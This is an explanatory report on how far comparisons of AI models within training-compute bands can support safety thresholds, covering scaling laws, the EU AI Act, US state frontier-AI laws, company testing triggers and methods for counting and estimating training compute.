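# How reliable are capability comparisons within training-compute classes as a basis for AI safety thresholds?

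## What is a compute-class comparison, and what would it be used to show?

In a compute-class comparison, an analyst takes artificial intelligence (AI) models whose training compute falls within one band, looks at what they can do, and draws a conclusion about one of them or about the whole band. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a model like the one behind ChatGPT, training means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the model handles text, images or code well. People who study or regulate AI often group models by training compute because models with more of it have, on the whole, been more capable. The conclusion matters for safety when people use it to decide whether to test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, or whether to add safeguards.

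Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication in the number format that most AI training uses. A FLOP count is a total rather than a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that performs up to 312 trillion such operations a second. In a week at that speed, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, so 10,000 of these chips would need a little over five weeks for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Real runs take longer because they fall short of the chips' top speed.

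The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several stages at which AI models use compute. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material to give it a broad base of information. They then refine it in post-training, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model. It can also take a lot of compute, since "reasoning" models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and their answers often improve with more compute. Training compute does not include inference compute. Whether it should include post-training compute is disputed, and Heim and Koessler would leave post-training out.

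Researchers measure what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, a well-known example, has exam-like questions on 57 academic subjects. Safety rules can use thresholds based on either compute or capability. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model; the European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

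Compute thresholds and capability thresholds serve different purposes, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats neither as a substitute for the other. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. A capability test can't be run until the model exists, and a good one takes skill and time. If compute roughly predicted what a model could do, much of this testing would be unnecessary.

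### Why compute became a stand-in for capability

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Loss is a measure of how poor those predictions are, so lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

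L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is a floor, the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a model of finite size and the third is the penalty for finite training. Training compute C is roughly 6 × N × D, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more text. When the developer makes that choice as well as possible, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, set out, the formula reduces to a relation between loss and compute alone:

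L − E is proportional to C^(−k), where k = αβ/(α + β)

This is a scaling law. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the original data, found that the published constants fitted it badly, and estimated new ones, with a floor of about 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 and 0.366. These give a k of about 0.18, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.97, and ten times the compute, allocated well, lowers it to about 1.92.

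The curve is smooth, so a developer can use it to plan. But it describes a fixed recipe, which in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) means the same algorithms and data within the same family of models. With another recipe, the same compute can produce a different model. Hoffmann and colleagues showed this with Gopher and Chinchilla, which took the same number of FLOP to train. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU and Chinchilla 67.6%. With the corrected constants, the formula gives losses of roughly 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of about half the improvement that ten times the compute would have brought.

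Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every collection in a broad comparison, but did worse on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. This can happen because loss is an average over everything in the text, and any one skill, such as spotting a flaw in a piece of code, contributes very little to it. Loss can therefore fall because the model has improved at other skills, without improving at that one. Also, when a test marks answers only right or wrong, the score can stay near zero while the model gets closer to the answer, and then jump.

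A particular ability often does not improve predictably as the loss improves. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. On the other tasks, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse as the loss improved, scattered widely or showed no trend. The 39% figure may not hold elsewhere, because the same task could follow a clean trend in one research group's set-up and an irregular one in another's. At least one task also appeared to show no trend only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

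On the other side, Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and others. It found that models with equal loss had equal capabilities, even when they differed in size, architecture and how text was split into tokens, provided the pre-training data stayed the same. That condition is hard for a compute class to meet, because rival developers assemble their own data and seldom publish the details.

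Inferring danger from capability takes another step. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Risk also depends on who might misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. None of the three correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is only "a very crude proxy for risk".

### A class of three models

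A compute class is a stated range of training compute, usually spanning a factor of ten, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The term has no standard definition, and some comparisons use looser classes. Ethan Mollick's 2024 essay *Scaling*, published in One Useful Thing, makes an informal compute-class comparison. It sorts chatbots into generations by the scale of their training and says that five leading "Gen2" models, all within a factor of ten of each other, had "roughly similar levels" of intelligence.

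Mollick's next generation, "Gen3", also shows how easily a model can be put in the wrong class. In a later essay in One Useful Thing, he set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. After the essay appeared, Anthropic told him that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, a correction that Simon Willison's Weblog reproduces. Outsiders often don't get such information from developers, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, has to estimate training compute where developers disclose too little.

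Here is how a more formal comparison might run, with three invented models.

| Invented model | Training compute | General benchmark | Hacking exercises solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 71% | 6 of 40 |
| Birch | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 75% | 8 of 40 |
| Cedar | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 74% | not yet tested |

Suppose a safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 20 of the 40 exercises. An analyst notes that a new model, Cedar, belongs to the same class as Alder and Birch and has a general score between theirs, and that both of those models solved far fewer than 20. The analyst concludes that Cedar probably solves seven or eight exercises too, and needs neither the test nor the safeguards.

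This guess is sensible, but it depends on several assumptions. Cedar's compute figure must be about right, because Cedar would belong to the next class up if the true figure were 30% higher. Two neighbours must be enough to show how much models in this class vary. Scores on the general benchmark must rise and fall with hacking ability. Cedar's developer must not have spent months of post-training on security work, because that could enable Cedar to solve 25 exercises with its general score still at 74%. Alder and Birch must also have been tested with good elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and inference compute that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Weak elicitation would make the two models look safer than they are.

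A model's class is also only a rough guide to its training compute. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP shares a class with one trained with 9.5 × 10^25, almost nine times as much. That second model is in a different class from one at 1.05 × 10^26, although their compute differs by only about a tenth. Even under an ideal scaling law, models at opposite ends of a class can differ by nearly a third of the loss above the floor.

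### Filter, reference group, reason to wait

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the comparison is for. Its most modest use is as a filter, where compute determines only which models need testing. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an "initial filter" that leads to capability tests, and the Frontier Model Forum calls this the best role for compute. Wide variation above the threshold is acceptable in a filter, because if half the models in a class turn out to be harmless, the only result is some unnecessary testing. The filter fails if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because that model won't be tested. Using compute as a filter therefore requires only that models under a given amount of compute be very unlikely to have the ability in question.

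The analyst's verdict on Cedar used the class differently, as a reference group. The argument is that a model is ordinary for its class and therefore adds no new risk. It relies on the idea of marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The argument requires models in a class to be similar in the dangerous ability itself, because "ordinary" means little if they vary widely. There is reason to expect wide variation, since *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds large differences in how efficiently models turn compute into benchmark performance, even among models from one developer. Models with the same ability can also pose different risks. If Birch is available only through a monitored service and anyone can download Cedar, Cedar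 adds risk even when the two score the same.

A developer may also compare a new model with its own tested predecessor and postpone new tests on the grounds that compute has grown too little to matter. This is safer in one respect than comparing rivals' models, since a single developer may keep much of its data and method from one model to the next, and scaling laws hold best under those conditions. Under the corrected formula, doubling compute removes only about 12% of the loss above the floor. But this reasoning holds only if nothing except compute has changed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can shift performance substantially while pre-training compute stays the same, and Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at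 the time of use. Even with an unchanged recipe, a small fall in loss may cause a jump in a particular skill.

Both the reference group and the postponed test use compute in place of a measurement of the model, and sometimes as grounds for going ahead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* objects to using compute as grounds for going ahead, because it is too imperfect a proxy to define the conditions under which a risky activity may proceed. This objection doesn't apply to using compute as a filter, because a filter sends the models it catches on to further scrutiny. Evidence about compute estimates, variation within a class or post-training therefore has to meet a separate standard for each use. An error of a factor of two in a compute figure might be tolerable in a filter with a cautious threshold but invalidate the claim that compute has barely grown.

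## What do laws and company safety frameworks use training compute to decide?

Laws that mention training compute use it mainly to decide which developers have duties such as testing, publishing and reporting. A developer has these duties if its model was trained with more than a stated number of FLOP, and usually doesn't otherwise. The threshold varies by jurisdiction. The invented models Alder, Birch and Cedar, with 2, 5 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP, would all be above the European Union's threshold and below those in California, New York and Illinois. Company safety frameworks have instead used compute to decide when a new model differs enough from its predecessor to need new tests.

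### The European Union's presumption

The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official online text of the AI Act's central rule with amendments to 27 July 2026, sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. If the total compute used to train a model exceeds this threshold, the Act presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore "systemic risk". Its provider, usually the developer, must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

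High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that this level will rise as models improve. The compute figure stays fixed until the Commission amends it. The guidelines don't bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

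A provider should estimate a model's training compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the estimate to two significant digits and the method used to calculate it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep track of the compute used, because later training can push the model over the threshold.

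The provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit actual or forecast benchmark results, preferably with details of the model's design, data and training. Planned safeguards don't help the case, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they address. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

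The European Commission also considers how far a contested model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP when it judges whether the model is among the most advanced. This is close to using a compute class as a reference group, because compute serves as evidence of the model's rank among others. A provider whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would presumably have an easier case than one whose model used 9 × 10^25 FLOP and had the same scores.

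The guidelines also allow forecasts "based on scaling analyses", so a provider could try to leave the category before its model exists. Such forecasts are much weaker evidence than test results, because a forecast made just before one of the sudden jumps that Lourie, Hu and Cho found would be too low. The duty to notify again gives some protection, but only once somebody has tested the finished model.

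Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The provider can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after designation, and it must give new reasons.

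The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, but someone has to notice the model first. According to the 2025 guidelines, only compute-based criteria oblige a provider to notify the Commission, until the Commission adopts further benchmarks or indicators. A developer that trains an unusually capable model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP therefore has no duty to report it.

The Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It had not changed the figure by 27 July 2026, when a package of amendments to the Act entered into force. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. Enforcement of these duties began on 2 August, according to the European Commission's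 *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

Pressure to change the threshold has grown all the same. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities and gave less priority to systemic-risk criteria. If the Commission keeps to that order, it will revise the threshold before it develops alternatives. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

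### Which models count as general-purpose, and who answers for a modified one

The European Commission uses a much lower threshold to help decide whether the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Chinchilla, at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, would be above this threshold and far below the one for systemic risk. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, although some open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement.

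The Commission uses the 10^23 FLOP threshold to indicate whether a model has a broad range of abilities, but calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". What the model can do takes precedence over the threshold. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can exceptionally count as general-purpose if it does a wide range of tasks well. The Commission chose compute partly because it combines model size and amount of data in one number that small companies can estimate without a long list of tests.

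A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the modifier takes on a provider's duties above 2 × 10^25. When the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk this is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so in this example the limit is a sixth of what it would be if the original developer had disclosed the figure.

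This is the same reasoning a developer uses when it postpones tests because compute has barely grown. The European Commission says it set the limit as a fraction because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute in a larger model. But the fraction is a poor measure of what the model learns from that data, and a firm could fine-tune a model for hacking with far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could presumably still treat such a firm as a provider, because the rule is only indicative and the underlying question is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the one-third criterion at present.

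The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original developer's later work. The Commission regards everything the developer does to a model after the main pre-training run starts as part of the same model's life, and the duty to assess systemic risks continues throughout. A developer therefore can't avoid reassessment in the EU merely because its post-training used little compute.

### The American line at 10^26

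Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first American compute threshold. It required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The reports had to cover safety tests and the protection of model weights (parameters). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

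Three states have since adopted the higher figure. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the only one of the three laws in force in late 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use that much compute, so the threshold applies before there is a model to test.

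California imposes fairly light duties based on training compute alone. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only a "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The company, rather than the state, sets the capability thresholds, and its framework must describe how it sets and assesses them.

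Suppose a company with $400 million in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It must publish the basic facts and report incidents, but SB 53 doesn't require it to have a framework for testing dangerous capabilities. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose largest model used 9 × 10^25 FLOP isn't a frontier developer under the law, however well the model performs. The revenue threshold spares small firms some costs, but revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

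An earlier version of the bill was broader. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 53*, legislators addressed opponents' concerns by removing foundation models below the compute threshold, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. But the final law's findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

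California has an annual review in place of the Attorney General's power. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The compute threshold changes only if the Legislature then acts, whereas in the EU the Commission can begin the change itself.

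New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended it, uses the same 10^26 training-compute threshold and $500 million test as California, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office. The office can make rules to implement the law and consider extra reporting requirements, and from 2028 it may recommend changes to the law in its annual reports.

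The original RAISE Act depended more on compute. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, it counted a developer as large if it had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this with the revenue test. The original also covered distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer uses a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The amended definitions have no such clause, so a distilled model well below 10^26 FLOP can now fall outside the law despite having much of the larger model's ability.

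Illinois followed with SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute and revenue figures. From 2028, large frontier developers must have a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law's framework and transparency requirements. The auditor can see unredacted material, which could help to confirm a compute figure. But only large frontier developers need an audit, so it won't catch a company that wrongly classifies its model as below the compute threshold.

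None of the three definitions of a frontier model includes a capability test. A developer can't get a model excluded by showing that it is weak, and the definitions don't allow officials to add a strong model that falls below the compute threshold. The three laws also lack the executive order's separate compute threshold for biological models. A specialised model of DNA or proteins might not qualify at any amount of compute, because a foundation model must be trained on a broad data set and designed for general output.

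### When companies test again

The early company frameworks used increases in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, to decide when to test models for dangerous capabilities. If a developer doubles its raw compute and improves its methods so that they need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 required new tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 called for them whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 aimed to have them done for every sixfold increase.

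Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a fourfold increase in compute cuts the loss above the floor by about 22%, and a sixfold increase cuts it by about 27%. All three intervals are narrower than a compute class. If one developer had made both Alder and Cedar with the same methods, Cedar would have had four times Alder's effective compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required new tests for Cedar, even though the two models are in the same class.

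Anthropic's 2023 policy also included a margin: it aimed for tests that would give warning while a model would still need six times its effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Since the next tests came after a fourfold increase, a model that had just passed should not have been able to reach that level before then. The margin works only if the dangerous ability grows fairly steadily with effective compute. Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore added a three-month limit between tests to catch improvements from fine-tuning.

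Later versions relied less on the multiples. Anthropic's October 2024 policy kept the fourfold increase but tied it to performance on automated tests in risky domains. Six months of accumulated post-training and elicitation improvements were an alternative trigger. OpenAI's April 2025 version dropped the doubling and covered any new deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards did not address. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision promised regular tests without a fixed multiple. Companies revise these documents often, so the multiples show what the named versions required but may not reflect commitments in force in late 2026.

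In these frameworks, training compute affected when a company tested a model, while capability thresholds determined what the company had to do about the results. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2024 was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic technical background. To test for it, Anthropic worked out how such a person might cause harm and what help they would need. It then tested the model on those steps, tried to draw out its full ability, and forecast whether further post-training would take it over the threshold before the next round of testing. OpenAI's 2025 framework starts with automated tests and can follow them with "deep dives", such as experts trying to get dangerous help from the model.

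In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. It based this decision on capability tests, which a comparison with models of similar training compute could not have replaced.

The table puts the legal lines beside the earlier company triggers.

| Instrument | Compute figure | What crossing it triggers | Can a capability finding override it? |
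|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Yes, in both directions |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, plus language, image or video output | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Yes, in both directions |
| EU guidelines, modified models | A third of the original compute | A provider's duties for the modifier | Possibly, as the figure is indicative |
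| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological models | Reports to the federal government | No |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Basic publication and incident reports; framework and risk assessments if revenue exceeds $500 million | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations | As in California, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | No |
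| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations | As in California, plus yearly audits of large developers; frameworks and audits from 2028 | No |
| Anthropic, 2023 and 2024 versions | 4 times effective compute | New capability tests | Yes, test results determine the safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2023 version | More than 2 times effective compute | New capability tests | Yes, test results determine the safeguards |
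| Google DeepMind, 2024 version | 6 times effective compute | New capability tests | Yes, test results determine the response |

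## How is training compute counted and estimated, and how large is the error?

To compare a model with a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP, a developer has to decide which operations to count and then work out how many there were. The first step was easy when the EU drafted the AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90% to 99% of total training compute, according to an essay by Epoch AI and staff from Google DeepMind. Developers now also use a good deal of compute on reinforcement learning, on generating training text with other models, and on running models that teach or grade the one in training. Official and industry rules treat these activities differently.

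### What belongs in the total

In the annex to its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities when they check whether the model meets the systemic-risk threshold. Providers can leave out evaluations, failed experiments, and research that only added to staff knowledge. They can also leave out recomputation, in which chips repeat a calculation because storing the first result would take too much memory.

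*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a narrower test. It would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The study applies this test to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only parameter updates would miss over 99% of the compute. The test counts the search, because the positions it produced were tailored to the program at that stage of its training and would have been little use for training another.

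The rules diverge most on synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model. If the data are not public, the European Commission wants providers to count the compute used to generate them, including any samples they discarded. Public synthetic data are exempt because a provider may be unable to tell them from other public text. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute for all reusable synthetic data, because a developer could train any number of models on them, although they acknowledge that an explanatory passage in the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. Epoch AI also leaves synthetic data generation out of its estimates. For phi-4, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case, generating the data took about 25% as much compute as pre-training.

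Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because the model has to write responses before it can learn from them. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter for each token the model processes while generating responses and 6 for training on it, for a total of 8. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also counts a pass through a reference model, a second model whose predictions serve as a comparison, which raises the total to 10. Counting only the training step would give 6. The difference was trivial when reinforcement learning took 1% of the budget, but Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

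Developers may also use a teacher model (the larger model in distillation) or a reward model (which scores responses during reinforcement learning). Neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues would normally count the compute used to train these models. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run a teacher model if its output is specific to the model being trained.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute gives no rule for synthetic data, teacher models or reward models. It deals mostly with simpler questions, on which it largely agrees with the Commission. Both exclude recomputation and discarded versions of a model. If a developer joins several separately trained models and then trains the result further, the compute of all of them counts.

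Chips can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and they work faster with fewer bits. All four groups count every operation equally, regardless of this numerical precision. Erben and colleagues justify this by arguing that, for the same number of FLOP, a model trained at 32 bits is only marginally better than one trained at 16.

| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Epoch AI |
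|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Count, unless the data are public | Leave out if reusable | No rule | Leave out |
| Generating responses in reinforcement learning | Count, under the general rule | Count | No rule | Count post-training; no separate rule |
| Running a teacher model | Count if it makes non-public data | Count if its output is specific to the new model | No rule | Leave out |
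| Training a teacher or reward model | Leave out | Usually leave out | No rule | Leave out |
| Operations at different precisions | Count equally | Count equally | Count equally | Count equally |

### One model with two totals

These differences can move a model to another class. Suppose a developer pre-trains a hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model, Dogwood, on 13 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning on another trillion tokens, at 8 FLOP per parameter per token, adds 0.8 × 10^24. The developer also uses a larger, 400-billion-parameter model to write 2.5 trillion tokens of private training text, and keeps only the best of it. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, writing the text uses 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, or about a quarter of the compute used for pre-training, as with phi-4.

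Training Dogwood took 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP under Epoch AI's convention, which puts it in the class below 10^25. Under the European Commission's rule, it took 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts it in the next class up, and the AI Act therefore presumes that it has systemic risk. If the developer had published all the generated text, the Commission's total for the same model would presumably also be 8.6 × 10^24.

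Neither total includes the compute used to train the larger model. If that model was trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training took 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the Commission's count.

Dogwood's two totals differ by 23%, so it changes class only because it is close to a boundary. At current proportions, the choice of rule would rarely matter for a model in the middle of a class. It would matter more if developers used most of their compute for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which Epoch AI's essay describes as possible for reasoning training.

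An analyst who takes compute figures from a database also needs to check which training phases they cover. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how it fills in its database, puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column, but the essay describes Epoch AI's estimates as the sum of pre-training and post-training compute. For a model with heavy post-training, the two descriptions could lead to quite different numbers.

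### Counting the operations

A developer or outside analyst can estimate compute directly by counting the operations that training requires. The calculation follows from how training works. In a forward pass, the model makes its predictions, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. A backward pass then works out how to adjust the parameters, at about twice the cost. Together they take 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and for N parameters and D training tokens this gives the familiar formula:

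C = 6 × N × D

A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks and sends each token through only a few of them, so N should include only the parameters active for each token. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. Using the full 397 billion would overstate its compute by a factor of about 23 and put it at least one class too high. The European Commission's formula uses the total number of parameters, but the Commission offers it only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

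For a large model with known inputs, the formula is accurate enough for almost any purpose. It omits some of the computation in attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a text, and this computation increases with the length of the text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of training on much longer ones. In Erben and colleagues' comparison, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for this model, about 6% less than a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the omitted attention computation was about 2% of the total.

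The error can be larger for small models. Epoch AI counts the operations layer by layer for the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* and gets about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The simple formula, applied to all 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, or 38% more. Most of the excess comes from about 62 million parameters in embeddings, which are tables that turn words into numbers. Looking up a word in these tables takes almost no arithmetic. Embeddings make up a much smaller share of a large model's parameters.

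Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the information, and the Frontier Model Forum also considers this the more precise approach. But many developers keep their parameter and token counts secret, so analysts often have to estimate compute from the hardware.

### Chips, time and utilisation

The hardware method starts from the chips that a developer used and how long they ran:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

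The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's documentation and depends on the number format. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips reach. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60%.

Epoch AI demonstrates the method on ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. According to the developer's blog post, one version, iGPT-L, trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips running for one day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is 2.16 × 10^8 chip-seconds. At each chip's peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second, the total would be 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Assuming 30% utilisation, Epoch AI estimates that training used 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

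The developer reported only the chip-time, so Epoch AI had to assume the utilisation and the number format, which determines the chips' peak speed. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP, and a different number format could change it more than the change in utilisation does. For MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one V100 for a week, the unreported format could change the estimate by a factor of four.

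The assumed utilisation can determine whether a model's estimated compute exceeds a threshold. To justify its 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, the European Commission estimated the compute of an unnamed image generator that used 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. It assumed 50% utilisation and got about 10^23 FLOP. At 30%, the result would be 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

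Better measurements of utilisation can change the estimate a great deal. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters built a model by continuing to train Qwen3.5-397B, and applies the Commission's hardware method to each stage. The longest stage, which resembled pre-training, ran on 128 Nvidia B200 chips for just under 12 days at an estimated 85% utilisation and used 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Utilisation was 66% for two short stages of training on preferred and rejected answers, and 35% and 56% for two stages of reinforcement learning. The total was 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.2 times the estimate from assuming 30% utilisation at every stage.

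Chen and colleagues measured these rates on a smaller model and applied them to the large one. The rates for reinforcement learning also varied widely, with stated margins of 16.5 percentage points around the 35% rate and 19.3 around the 56% rate. If both were wrong by the full margin in the same direction, the total would change by about 16%.

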